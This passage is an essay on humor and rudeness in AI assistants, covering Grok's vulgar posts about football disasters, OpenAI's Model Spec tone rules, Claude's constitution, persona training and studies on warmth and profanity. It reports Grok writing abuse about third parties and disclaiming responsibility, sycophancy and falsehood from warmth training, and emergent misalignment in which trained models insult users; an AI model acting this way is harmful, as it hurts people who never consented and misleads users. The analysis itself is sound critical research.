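The harm is probably small in any case. Engadget's *Alexa+ can now swear, thanks to a new personality style* reports that its writer couldn't get Sassy to say anything stronger than "damn" and "hell". Amazon told the site that Sassy would avoid hate speech and personal attacks, but it also promises a "clever comeback", which has to be aimed at somebody.

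Broadcasters have long faced the problem that some of their audience didn't choose the program. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026) that viewers and listeners find discriminatory language more problematic than swearing. If the same holds for smart speakers, a joke about the mother-in-law's accent would bother her more than a bleeped curse, and Amazon's age check focuses on the lesser concern.

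### Grok's roasts of people who never agreed

In early March 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, for "vulgar" posts and told it not to hold back. One asked for a post about Liverpool's supporters and the stadium disasters at Hillsborough and Heysel. Another asked for a roast of Diogo Jota, a Liverpool player who had died with his brother in a car crash the previous July, in a request that called Jota his brother's killer. An account with Celtic branding asked for vulgar remarks about Rangers, the club's Glasgow rival, and got a post about the fatal 1971 disaster at Rangers' stadium. Elliott's *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* reported that other users got Grok to write abuse about Islam and Hinduism.

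Grok publicly did as they asked. Its post about Hillsborough, where a crush in 1989 led to 97 deaths, blamed Liverpool's own supporters, as the police had at first. The families campaigned for decades to disprove this claim, and in 2016 new inquests found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. The post was obscene, and it also repeated a falsehood that had already badly harmed those families.

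When people objected, Grok's account replied that it had written the posts "strictly because users prompted me explicitly for vulgar roasts" and added, "No initiation of harm on my end" (BBC, *Clubs complain to X about 'sickening' Grok posts*). A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence of why it did something, but plenty of people would offer the same defense, so it deserves an answer.

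The defense rests on a confusion between the person who requests a roast and the person it is about. At a comedy roast they are the same person, or the target has at least agreed to take part. Here the people laughing had consented, but Jota could not, and nobody had asked his family or the Hillsborough families, for whom nothing about the exchange was playful.

In another reply, Grok's account said that the Hillsborough post wasn't hate speech under UK law, because the law protects characteristics such as race and religion but not support for a football club. It called the post an exaggerated response to a request for "football banter". Even if that is right about hate speech law, the argument doesn't cover the posts about Islam and Hinduism, because the reply itself lists religion as a protected characteristic. Material like the Hillsborough post can also break other laws. Elliott notes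 that prosecutors have been pursuing cases against fans who mock the disaster in chants at matches.

Liverpool and Manchester United both complained to X. United complained about posts on the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight players. X removed only some of the posts. It had opened an internal investigation by March 8 (Vurley, 2026, *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*). Its head of government affairs told members of Parliament that engineers were working to prevent a repeat (Particle News, *X investigates Grok after offensive posts on Hillsborough and Munich*).

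Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* reported that some requests for "vulgar" comments no longer got an answer, which might mean that the company had blocked certain wording. That would be a clumsy fix, because it would stop a user who wanted a vulgar roast of their own haircut but still allow a vulgar post about Hillsborough if the request was worded differently.

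The UK government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and pointed to the Online Safety Act of 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content, reduce that risk, and take such content down quickly once they know of it. Ofcom enforces the Act and can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order internet providers to block a site.

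These duties concern illegal content, and a vile post can be legal. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, and it neither searches the web nor can produce pornography. The Act therefore wouldn't apply if such a chatbot gave a user the same roast in private, whereas on X other people could read it. This legal distinction roughly matches the limits of consent, because the only audience in a private chat is the person who asked for the roast.

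Ofcom had already opened an investigation into X in January over sexual images made with Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in mid-October and had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. The summary doesn't mention the football posts. News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026) reported that X promised Ofcom in May to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, but such a promise helps only if the post counts as illegal.

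Some people think the government should not have intervened. Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* argues that holding X responsible for what users request makes no sense, because Grok is merely a tool that produces nothing until somebody prompts it. The article also argues that users should be free to post tasteless things without officials punishing them.

The tool argument is unconvincing because Grok composed these posts and published them under its own name, on a network with the same owner. Someone using a word processor has to write the abuse themselves. The user who called Jota a killer shares the blame, because the request contained the lie.

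The part about freedom is stronger, and it doesn't rely on consent. Free societies let people say many cruel things about others who would never agree to them. The government complained that the posts went against "British values and decency", but that isn't a legal test, and someone can dislike the posts without wanting ministers to apply it. But a right to post something doesn't make it respectful or oblige a company to write it for anyone who asks.

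### The case for rude machines

In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) argue that today's assistants are servile and flattering, and that disagreeable, dismissive or even insulting systems could sometimes benefit users in ways beyond enjoyment. Such a system might act as an opponent in a game, attack the user's ideas, or attack the user's behavior, looks or character.

The researchers first tried antagonistic models on themselves. One described a personal difficulty to a model with antagonistic instructions, which replied with something like "why are you even thinking about this?" The researcher put the phone down and got on with other things. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher typing without relieving any distress. Another researcher still brainstorms with "Debbie Downer", a prompt that makes the model harshly criticize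 every idea. But in the same tests, Llama-2 told one of them that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

Cai and colleagues then held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people in five teams invented antagonistic products. One was an assistant that would help young people practice coming out as gay by playing a hostile listener. Another was a pair of smart glasses that would make rude comments about the wearer's clothes and posture to teach them to look richer.

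From this they drew three conditions for doing it responsibly. The first is consent, which for them means a thorough briefing beforehand and an emergency stop, like a safeword. A user who wants their ideas attacked hasn't agreed to attacks on their identity. The second is context, since a remark that helps someone one day may hurt them the next. They want designers to ask users about their state of mind and not rely only on sensors that guess it. The third is framing, a story or stated purpose that gives the user some distance. In the rehearsal for coming out, the user knows that the machine is playing the part of a hostile listener.

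Cynical does rather badly by these standards. The user gets a one-line description and can easily opt out, but nothing checks their mood. Sassy also gives a warning. But a full briefing and a safeword would be absurd for jokes as mild as the one about the raccoon. The conditions make more sense for products like the smart glasses.

Cai and colleagues admit they have no controlled evidence that any of this works. Workshop participants imagined products rather than using them. They came from university mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, and most were keen on new technology. The rude robot trainer that got people to squat harder gives the idea a little outside support.

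The benefits of antagonistic AI also probably don't come from its rudeness. The definition of antagonism ranges from disagreement to humiliation, and the most believable benefits, such as better ideas, come from the disagreement. Naveed and Fain's objective persona disagreed firmly even though it was instructed to be respectful. Cai and colleagues reply that they found criticism easier to take when it was funny. They may have, but they had built the system and knew what to expect.

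They also acknowledge that consent has limits. Someone who has had a careful briefing and can quit at any time may still come away hurt, so they suggest a debriefing afterward.

Before publishing a paper, one group of researchers asked GPT-4 to be as antagonistic as possible about their draft. It accused them of neglecting ethics and having no evidence. They felt defensive, then revised the paper. This suggests harsh criticism can be useful, although a polite reviewer could have made the same two points.

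### A bereavement in Cynical mode

Suppose a user chose the Cynical setting in January and types in March, "My mother died this morning. What do I need to do first?" The assistant should drop the sarcasm without waiting for a request. The user knows what the setting does and can switch it off, but their consent is most sensibly read as covering only ordinary days, and it would be cruel to make them visit a settings menu now.

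OpenAI also promises direct answers "when it matters", but it is less clear how well ChatGPT keeps that promise. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* describes a November 2025 test in which the writer told ChatGPT's Cynical personality that he felt stressed and wanted tips for relaxing. ChatGPT joked that stress comes with being human, said it was "not thrilled" that he was dealing with it, and offered its help "begrudgingly". He complained that this was neither cynical nor sarcastic, so the personality had evidently softened.

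The mock reluctance is about right for a stressful week. It would be dreadful after a death, because a grieving person shouldn't have to work out that it's a joke. We can't tell from one test with mild stress how Cynical would respond to a death. The film-recommending bot was poor at judging when to joke, which is a reason to check Cynical before trusting it.

Suddenly becoming impersonal can also be a mistake. Some families joke at funerals, and a user who has bantered with an assistant for months may find the change chilling. Companion users complained about blunt, automated safety messages for much the same reason, and found them especially damaging in long relationships. The assistant could say, "I'm so sorry. Is anyone with you? I'll take you through the first steps, and most of the rest can wait." If the user replies that their mother would be furious to miss the gossip at her own funeral,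 they have shown they want to laugh, and the assistant can joke back.

### A roast every morning

The harder case is a user with low self-esteem who asks for a roast every day. They request it each time, so their consent doesn't depend on an old setting. They can stop whenever they like, and nobody else is involved. But they may call it a roast and still believe every word. A joke about being a failure is funny to them only if they don't think it is true, and a user who does think so may be looking for confirmation.

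An assistant can't tell from a request for insults whether they will harm the user, because an amateur comedian who enjoys the abuse would type the same thing. Research offers little guidance. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024) lists disrespectful and emotionally insensitive replies among the harms that users of conversational AI reported, and one user described demeaning and judgmental language. But nothing suggests that those users had asked for insults, and no study seems to have followed people who request them daily.

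Cai and colleagues would say that facing insults in a safe setting might build resilience, and they mention exposure therapy. But in that therapy, a therapist chooses the steps, monitors the patient and plans for the treatment to end, and nobody does any of this when a chatbot roasts someone daily.

Refusing outright would patronize the comedian and might feel like one more rejection to the other user. It seems better to start with the choice of target. An assistant can be merciless about a playlist or a haircut without questioning the person's worth. It can also watch for signs that the user is no longer joking, such as asking it to leave out the jokes or writing "be honest, this is what everyone thinks of me". Then it should stop and say why: "I'm happy to insult your playlist all week. But that last one didn't sound like a joke to you, and I don't think it's true."

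Frequent requests for roasts aren't a sign of a problem by themselves, since people also do crosswords every day. A change in the requests is more telling, but an assistant that doesn't remember past conversations can't notice a change from one to the next. An assistant with memory could, if its developer wants it to, though a developer that measures success by how often people come back has some reason not to look.

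Consent still matters here, because this user couldn't fairly complain that the assistant insulted them without permission. But a friend who got the same request every morning, and saw that the user was taking the jokes as facts, would stop making them even with permission.

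## Written rules for an assistant's tone

The developer of an assistant has to decide much of what counts as a joke gone too far in advance, for millions of people. Three developers have published some of their decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long set of rules with examples. Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude, mostly describes a character and explains the reasons for it. xAI has published the system prompts it gives its model, Grok.

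### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new version drops most of the detailed style rules and leaves more of the style to users' preferences. The older rules are still useful because they show what a company has to consider when it writes rules for tone. OpenAI also admits that training can lag behind the document, so the tone of some models now in use may reflect the older rules.

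OpenAI (2025) set out these rules on tone in the version of October 27, 2025. Each has a level of authority, which determines how easily somebody can override it:

| Rule | Level | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Be warm | Guideline | Friendliness, with humor and gentle wit where they fit |
| Be suitably professional | Guideline | The manner of a colleague rather than a close friend, and swearing only where it clearly fits |
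| Don't make unprompted personal comments | Guideline | No remarks about the user that they didn't ask for, such as praising their style in a weather report |
| Avoid being condescending or patronizing | Guideline | No dismissive or judgmental language, and no over-explaining |
| Don't engage in abuse | User | No gratuitous insults to individuals, unless somebody explicitly asks for them |
| Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups | Root | No insults that demean people for their race, religion, disability or a similar trait |

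Humor was on by default, as part of warmth. Under the rule, the assistant was supposed to offer "a spark of the unexpected" and not take itself too seriously, since "it's a matrix of numbers, after all!" Jokes like this, at the assistant's own expense, are the safest kind.

But none of the approved replies under the warmth rule contains a joke. In one example, the approved reply to a user who dreads Monday sympathizes and suggests planning something small to look forward to. OpenAI rejected a reply that proposed bribing oneself with a latte and declaring a day for comfortable socks, because it "is not subtle". Another rejected reply told a grounded teenager to sneak out of the window next time. OpenAI says examples should also demonstrate a tone that is hard to describe in prose, but a reader who had only these examples might conclude that the company wanted hardly any humor.

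Similarly, under the rule on professionalism, a user should be able to show a reply to a coworker, teacher or doctor. Somebody who opens with "yooooooooo" can expect "Yo! What's up?" in return, while a plain "Hello" should get a plain greeting. A user who asks for rap lyrics with an obscenity in every line should get them, and a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit some swearing.

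OpenAI also had a rule that the assistant should say goodbye when the user does, and it marked "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a mistake in that situation. Companion apps that beg people to stay break this rule badly, and a shop assistant who asked the same question out of ordinary politeness would break it too.

### Why a roast outranks the rule against abuse

The levels of authority, from highest to lowest, are:

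1. **Root.** Fixed rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System.** Rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. **Developer.** Instructions from a business that builds something on the model, and defaults that such a business can change.
4. **User.** Requests from the person in the chat, and defaults that give way only to an explicit instruction.
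5. **Guideline.** Defaults that can give way to context alone, such as the user's own tone.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that he is a short, balding computer science professor and asks for a roast. The model should reason roughly like this:

1. It gathers the instructions that might apply. These include the request, the rule against abuse, the rule against hateful content and the guidelines on tone.
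2. It checks the request against everything above user level. Height and baldness aren't protected traits, so the root rule on hateful content doesn't forbid the roast. No developer has forbidden it either.
3. It compares the request with the rule against abuse. That rule is a user-level default, and the professor has explicitly asked for an exception.
4. It sets aside the guidelines that don't fit a roast. A professional manner would spoil it, and comments about his hair are no longer unprompted.
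5. It writes the roast. OpenAI's sample tells him that he can at least count his remaining hairs using set theory.

Under these rules, the assistant would be wrong to refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) uses the same case and describes the policy against abuse as having lower authority than the request. This differs slightly from the October 2025 text, which gives both user-level authority. There, the request takes precedence because explicit instructions override user-level defaults, and because the rule against abuse makes an exception for such instructions.

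Whether an instruction is explicit or implicit matters for teasing. If the professor had only joked about his own hair, the assistant could have relaxed its tone, because an implicit cue can override a guideline. It could not have started insulting him without an explicit request. OpenAI applies the same idea to facts. Tone can shift with the mood of the chat, but truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", so a user who jokes around should get the same information in looser wording.

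The exception for explicit requests has a gap because its wording doesn't require the target to agree. A user who asks for a roast of a named colleague is making an explicit request, as were the users who got Grok to mock dead footballers. The root rule would prohibit an attack on the colleague's religion but not one on his typing. Elsewhere, OpenAI told the model to consider what third parties would plausibly want, and a careful model could refuse on that basis. But it would have to infer this, because OpenAI provides a worked example for the professor and not for the colleague.

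The root rule can also forbid jokes that the user has agreed to. Suppose a user in a wheelchair asks for a roast about the wheelchair. The model still can't use insults that demean disabled people, because no user can override a root rule. It could joke about an office ramp that leads to a locked door, because that makes fun of the building. Some disabled comedians would reasonably find the restriction patronizing, but OpenAI can't check who is typing.

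Developers outrank users, so a homework app can forbid roasts even when a student asks for one. On a plain reading of the October 2025 text, a developer could also explicitly switch off the default against abuse and build an assistant that is rude to its users, within the root rules and OpenAI's separate usage policies. This is harmless when the assistant plays a surly innkeeper in a game, but not when it handles refunds and sneers at customers, whom the default would no longer protect.

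### The Massachusetts example

OpenAI's rule against condescension has one example, in which a user says, "Massachusetts is my favorite state!" In the approved reply, the assistant agrees that the state is wonderful, mentions its history and coastline, and asks whether the user has a favorite place there.

OpenAI gives two examples of bad replies to a user who calls Massachusetts a state. The first calls it a great "state", in quotation marks, and explains that it is more precisely a commonwealth. OpenAI calls this condescending. The second praises "a great commonwealth" without mentioning the change of word. OpenAI calls this subtle but still unnecessary, and warns that it could confuse people.

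The reply seems disrespectful in large part because it puts the user's own word in quotation marks to mark it as a mistake, much as a sarcastic speaker repeats a thought to mock it. The user was also sharing a fondness for a place and had not asked for a correction, but the reply corrects them as if they were a pupil.

The correction is wrong. Massachusetts calls itself a commonwealth, as do Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Virginia, but all four are states. OpenAI is therefore wrong to call the user's remark "a trivial inaccuracy" in its heading for the example. Condescending corrections are often mistaken, since people who are keen to correct others don't always check their facts first.

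The example is easy, though, because almost nobody would want that correction. OpenAI says its examples usually concern a hard prompt near an important boundary, and this one isn't near any. A more instructive example would have the user writing a quiz about official names, where the detail would help, or making a real but small mistake, such as saying they love spiders because they are such clever insects. A biology student would probably want to know that spiders aren't insects, but someone admiring a web in the garden might not care.

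A better test is whether the error affects anything the user is trying to do. OpenAI's guidance on a user who believes the Earth is flat is consistent with this. The assistant should mention the scientific consensus, and if the user isn't interested, it should hold its position without pressing the point. But a model that applied the Massachusetts example too broadly could withhold useful corrections, and Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests that users might rate it more highly for doing so.

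OpenAI also told the model to avoid excessive hedging, repeated apologies and reminders that it is an AI, partly because users may find such caution condescending. Refusals should never be preachy. When somebody asks for racist jokes, the model should decline and offer other jokes, without lecturing about treating everyone with kindness.

### How OpenAI changes the rules

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments give input. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. That phrase leaves unclear who makes the final decision if, for example, the product team wants more jokes and the safety team wants fewer.

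Four things usually prompt an update:

- public complaints and confusion, about either the text or the models' behavior
- problems that staff notice during development and testing, such as a rule that people read in different ways
- changes to the company's wider policies on behavior and safety
- new products and abilities, such as voice

People outside OpenAI can therefore influence the rules but don't approve them. If users complain that ChatGPT patronizes them, staff have to work out whether the rule is unclear or the model is breaking a clear rule. Rewriting the rule would help only if it is unclear. The company tries to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so a mismatch may also mean that training hasn't caught up.

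An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Be approachable", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarized as a warm, empathetic and helpful default that could be adapted. In September 2025, OpenAI expanded the principles and examples for the default personality. Thirteen months later, it retired most of the detailed guidance on style.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Care is the value closest to tone. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes considering the circumstances of the people affected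 and following relevant social and professional norms.

Relying on fewer written rules could suit humor well, because no list of rules can specify when a joke is welcome, and a model that has learned ordinary manners may need fewer instructions about them. In March, OpenAI had already said that some of its rules existed to make up for models that couldn't work out the right behavior from general principles.

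But in the same account, OpenAI argued that written rules let the public tell whether a behavior is a mistake or intended. A user who felt patronized in 2025 could point to a rule and an example. It is harder to hold anyone to a norm such as "act with care", because a developer can believe that almost any tone is caring. Social norms also differ, and friends in one city trade insults that would end a friendship elsewhere.

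Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the levels of authority fundamentally unchanged, so the reasoning about roasts still applies. He objects to the removal of two sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which OpenAI had filed under style. In his view, loving humanity isn't a matter of style. His objection is also sound with respect to tone, since an assistant that doesn't care about people could follow every rule on politeness and still sound cold.

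### Claude's constitution

Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and Claude's constitution as an attempt to describe character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened that difference. The version of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 contains few rules about tone and nothing like the Massachusetts example. Anthropic explains the character it wants Claude to have and leaves most of the details to Claude's judgment.

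The written rules cover humor only briefly. Anthropic wants Claude to be warm and direct, and to be able to have fun and play where appropriate. Claude may therefore joke, but it isn't expected to.

Anthropic lists preachy habits that make an assistant annoying and less useful, including piling on warnings, assuming bad intentions, and moralizing when nobody asked for ethical advice. The list also includes being condescending about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions. That is a more serious fault than correcting someone about Massachusetts. For example, an assistant that withholds a drug's side effects because they might frighten the patient is making the patient's decision for them.

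The clearest rule about respect limits what businesses, which Anthropic calls operators, can have Claude do. An operator can give Claude a name and a personality, restrict its topics and have it decline certain requests, but it can't turn Claude against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should refuse to demean or disrespect users in ways they wouldn't want, and it shouldn't manipulate them against their interests with false urgency, threats or appeals to emotion.

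This rule protects customers of the sneering refund service. OpenAI's default against abuse would not protect them if the developer switched it off. The words "in ways they would not want" allow the surly innkeeper, because people who play that game presumably enjoy him. Users can also ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. But Claude has to guess what a user would want, and the operator has usually written the instructions before that user arrives.

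### Grok's instructions

xAI made humor a selling point. When it announced Grok in November 2023, it promised answers with some wit and "a rebellious streak", and advised people who hate humor not to use it. It said it had modeled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic science fiction series. Early users could choose between a regular mode and a fun mode, which xAI dropped about a year later.

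In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after somebody altered the prompt without authorization and Grok started bringing up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Unlike published principles, published prompts let readers see the wording the model receives and when the company changes it. However, readers still can't see the training, and a prompt may not be the only instruction in the system.

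Grok's antisemitic posts on X that July showed both the advantage and the limit of written rules. xAI apologized and blamed a change in the code that fed instructions to Grok's account there. The instructions told Grok that it could make jokes when appropriate and shouldn't be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. They also told it to reply like a human and match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines had led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values, and removed them.

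Permission to joke when appropriate is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote. The instruction to reflect the tone of a post was riskier, because many posts on a public network are hateful, and an assistant that matches their tone becomes hateful too. OpenAI's "Yo!" also matches the user's tone, on a small scale, but OpenAI's levels of authority address the risk by letting a user's tone change the assistant's formality without allowing hateful content.

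### One message, three sets of rules

The documents differ in date and purpose, so the comparison is rough:

| Question | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 | xAI, 2023 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is humor on by default? | Yes, in small amounts | Allowed where it fits | Yes, as part of Grok's appeal |
| Who can turn up the edge? | Users and developers | Users, and businesses within limits | xAI through the prompt, and users by asking |
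| What is fixed? | No demeaning of protected groups | No business can make Claude demean users against their wishes | The lines about humor set no firm limit |
| What if the mood is unclear? | Make a safe guess or ask | Use judgment and consider the user's well-being | In July 2025, match the tone of the post |

A user who writes, "Ruined the eggs, ruined the brunch, ruined my sister's birthday. Classic me lol," might be telling a funny story or might be very upset. People often add "lol" in both cases.

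Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the assistant could relax its manner because the user has, and it could joke about the eggs. It couldn't reply "Yes, that does sound like you," because insults require an explicit request and the user hasn't made one. If the user had written that their family would be better off without them, a root-level rule about self-harm would apply, even with the "lol."

Claude's constitution would probably lead to a similar reply for a different reason. Claude has no rule about hints, but it is supposed to care about how the user is doing beyond the immediate request. If a business had given Claude a sarcastic personality, Claude would also have to consider whether this user wanted sarcasm about this birthday. Mocking oneself doesn't invite others to join in, and plenty of people who call themselves idiots would be hurt if a friend agreed.

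The instruction that xAI withdrew, to reflect the tone of the message, does worst when users mock themselves. An assistant that followed it would mock them too, and a tone that is self-deprecating when users take it with themselves is insulting when the assistant takes it with them.

The reply "Oh no, not the eggs. How did your sister take it?" might work for both moods. It is light enough for someone telling a funny story, and the question lets an upset user say so. OpenAI's older rules already included an instruction to ask when a user's intent was unclear, and the new version adds guidance on using memories and earlier conversations. If the user has joked about their cooking for months, the assistant can be sillier. If they mentioned last week that they and their sister had only just started speaking again, it should not joke about the eggs.

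## How a tone is trained, tested and changed

A written rule against joking about a ruined brunch has no effect until the developer changes the model or its instructions. Developers can do this in several ways, and each can affect more than the tone they meant to change.

### From a rule to a habit

The simplest way to train a tone is supervised fine-tuning, which means showing the model examples. A developer collects conversations with good replies, such as "Oh no, not the eggs. How did your sister take it?", and adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with ideal replies written by people or existing models.

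Examples can't cover everything, so OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts.

That weighting can determine the tone. Suppose, with invented scores, that a snarky reply gets 0.9 for how much users like it and 0.4 for respect, while a plain reply gets 0.6 and 0.8. If the two scores count equally, the plain reply totals 1.4 and the snarky reply 1.3. If liking counts double, the snarky reply totals 2.2 and the plain reply 2.0, so the model learns to be snarky even though nobody wrote a rule favoring snark.

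A system prompt is quicker to change than a model's training, but the model may lose a prompted tone when the conversation encourages a different one. Character training is meant to make the tone the model's default instead of a role it plays.

### Training a sarcastic model

Companies publish few details of their character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a complete method and used it to give 11 personas, including a humorous and a sarcastic one, to three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. It works like this:

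1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I use irony generously".
2. A larger "teacher" model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without it.
3. Training makes the small model favor the teacher's replies over its own.
4. The small model, now partly in character, writes 10,000 reflections on its own personality and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself.
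5. The researchers train it again on these 12,000 texts, which add details that the constitution left out.

The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, it compares how far training has raised the probability of the teacher's reply (c) with how far it has raised that of the model's own reply (r):

D = [log p(c) − log p₀(c)] − [log p(r) − log p₀(r)]

loss = log(1 + exp(−βD))

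In this formula, p is a reply's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and β (here 0.1) sets how strongly a given difference counts. D starts at 0, where the loss is about 0.69. Training reduces the loss by increasing D, so the model moves toward the sarcastic reply and away from its old one. Maiya and colleagues added two smaller terms to keep training stable and help the model generalize.

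*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO can transfer a teacher's unwanted behavior to the model being trained. A developer who uses a flattering teacher to train a sarcastic model might therefore get one that also flatters.

The humorous constitution allows gentle teasing if it stays respectful, and includes statements about context and other people's feelings. The sarcastic constitution calls for playfulness but has no statement about when to stop. It calls for exaggerated sarcasm in reply to obvious questions, so the model would mock someone who asks how to boil an egg because they have never done it. It also calls for sarcasm about exaggerated worries, so the model has to judge which worries are exaggerated.

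Maiya and colleagues show how the Llama model replied at each stage of training when asked for its favorite thing to talk about with humans. The original model listed eight topics. After DPO, it joked about people whose cats wake them at 4 a.m. After the full training, it made fun of the question and invited the user to "continue asking profound philosophical questions". Maiya and colleagues prefer the last reply because it responds to what the user said, whereas the DPO reply was a random collection of sarcastic remarks. The last reply is also ruder, because its target is the person asking rather than cat owners in general.

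The same happened on a more serious subject, when a user said they had heard that vaccines were mostly a way for doctors to make money. The sarcastic model's reply included "Another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research, no doubt", followed by the point that doctors generally get paid either way.

To test whether the personas would last, the researchers had the original model write a first reply and a trained model continue after the prompt "Tell me more". They then used a classifier to identify the persona. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, the classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma after the full training, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone. These are averages over all 11 personas, so the score for the sarcastic one may have been higher or lower.

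In another test, the researchers told the models to stop playing their character, and the trained models generally stayed in character better than models with only a system prompt. The researchers count this as robustness. But one of the instructions was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", which is a reasonable request. A user whose mother has just died might make it, and an assistant that stays sarcastic afterward is ignoring the user.

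An AI judge usually found the trained models' replies more coherent than those of models with only a system prompt (89% of the time for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma). The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher, and the researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may be circular. No users rated the personas. Knowledge and reasoning tests covered three other personas, so they don't show whether sarcasm or humor made the models less accurate.

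### What training for warmth did to accuracy

Changing a model's tone can affect its accuracy, at least when the new tone is warmer. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama.

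The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions:

| Test | What it checks | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

After allowing for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathized and agreed.

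The paper's abstract gives higher figures, with error rates rising by 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in a press release that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The average is a better guide to the effect on a typical question. Even that increase is serious, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply damaged the models. The warm replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

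The most useful check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Retraining a model to change its style therefore doesn't always make the model less accurate. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also caused errors, but the effect was weaker and less consistent.

"Cold" here meant direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers didn't train any model to mock people, so their results don't show that a rude assistant is more honest. A sarcastic model could become less accurate, for example by choosing the funnier of two answers.

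The size of the effect in current products is also uncertain. The models studied are older than today's assistants, companies may train more carefully, and few users may express sadness, state a false belief and ask a factual question in one message. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but nobody yet knows how well that would work.

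### Does a sharp tone spread?

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, although they typically still refused openly harmful requests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Insecure code can harm people, which raises the question of whether training on a merely coarse style has the same effect.

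In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, one researcher tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. An AI model rewrote factual answers about Wikipedia topics, adding plenty of swearing but keeping the information the same. Two models then screened out answers that were hostile to the reader or failed other checks, which left about 2,000 for training.

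The trained model swore, as expected, but it also became less coherent and sometimes insulted people. When a user wrote that they felt bored, it asked what was boring them and told them, in cruder words, not to be a coward about it. The training answers were supposed to contain no hostility to readers, so the model had apparently learned other traits of a foul-mouthed character along with the vocabulary.

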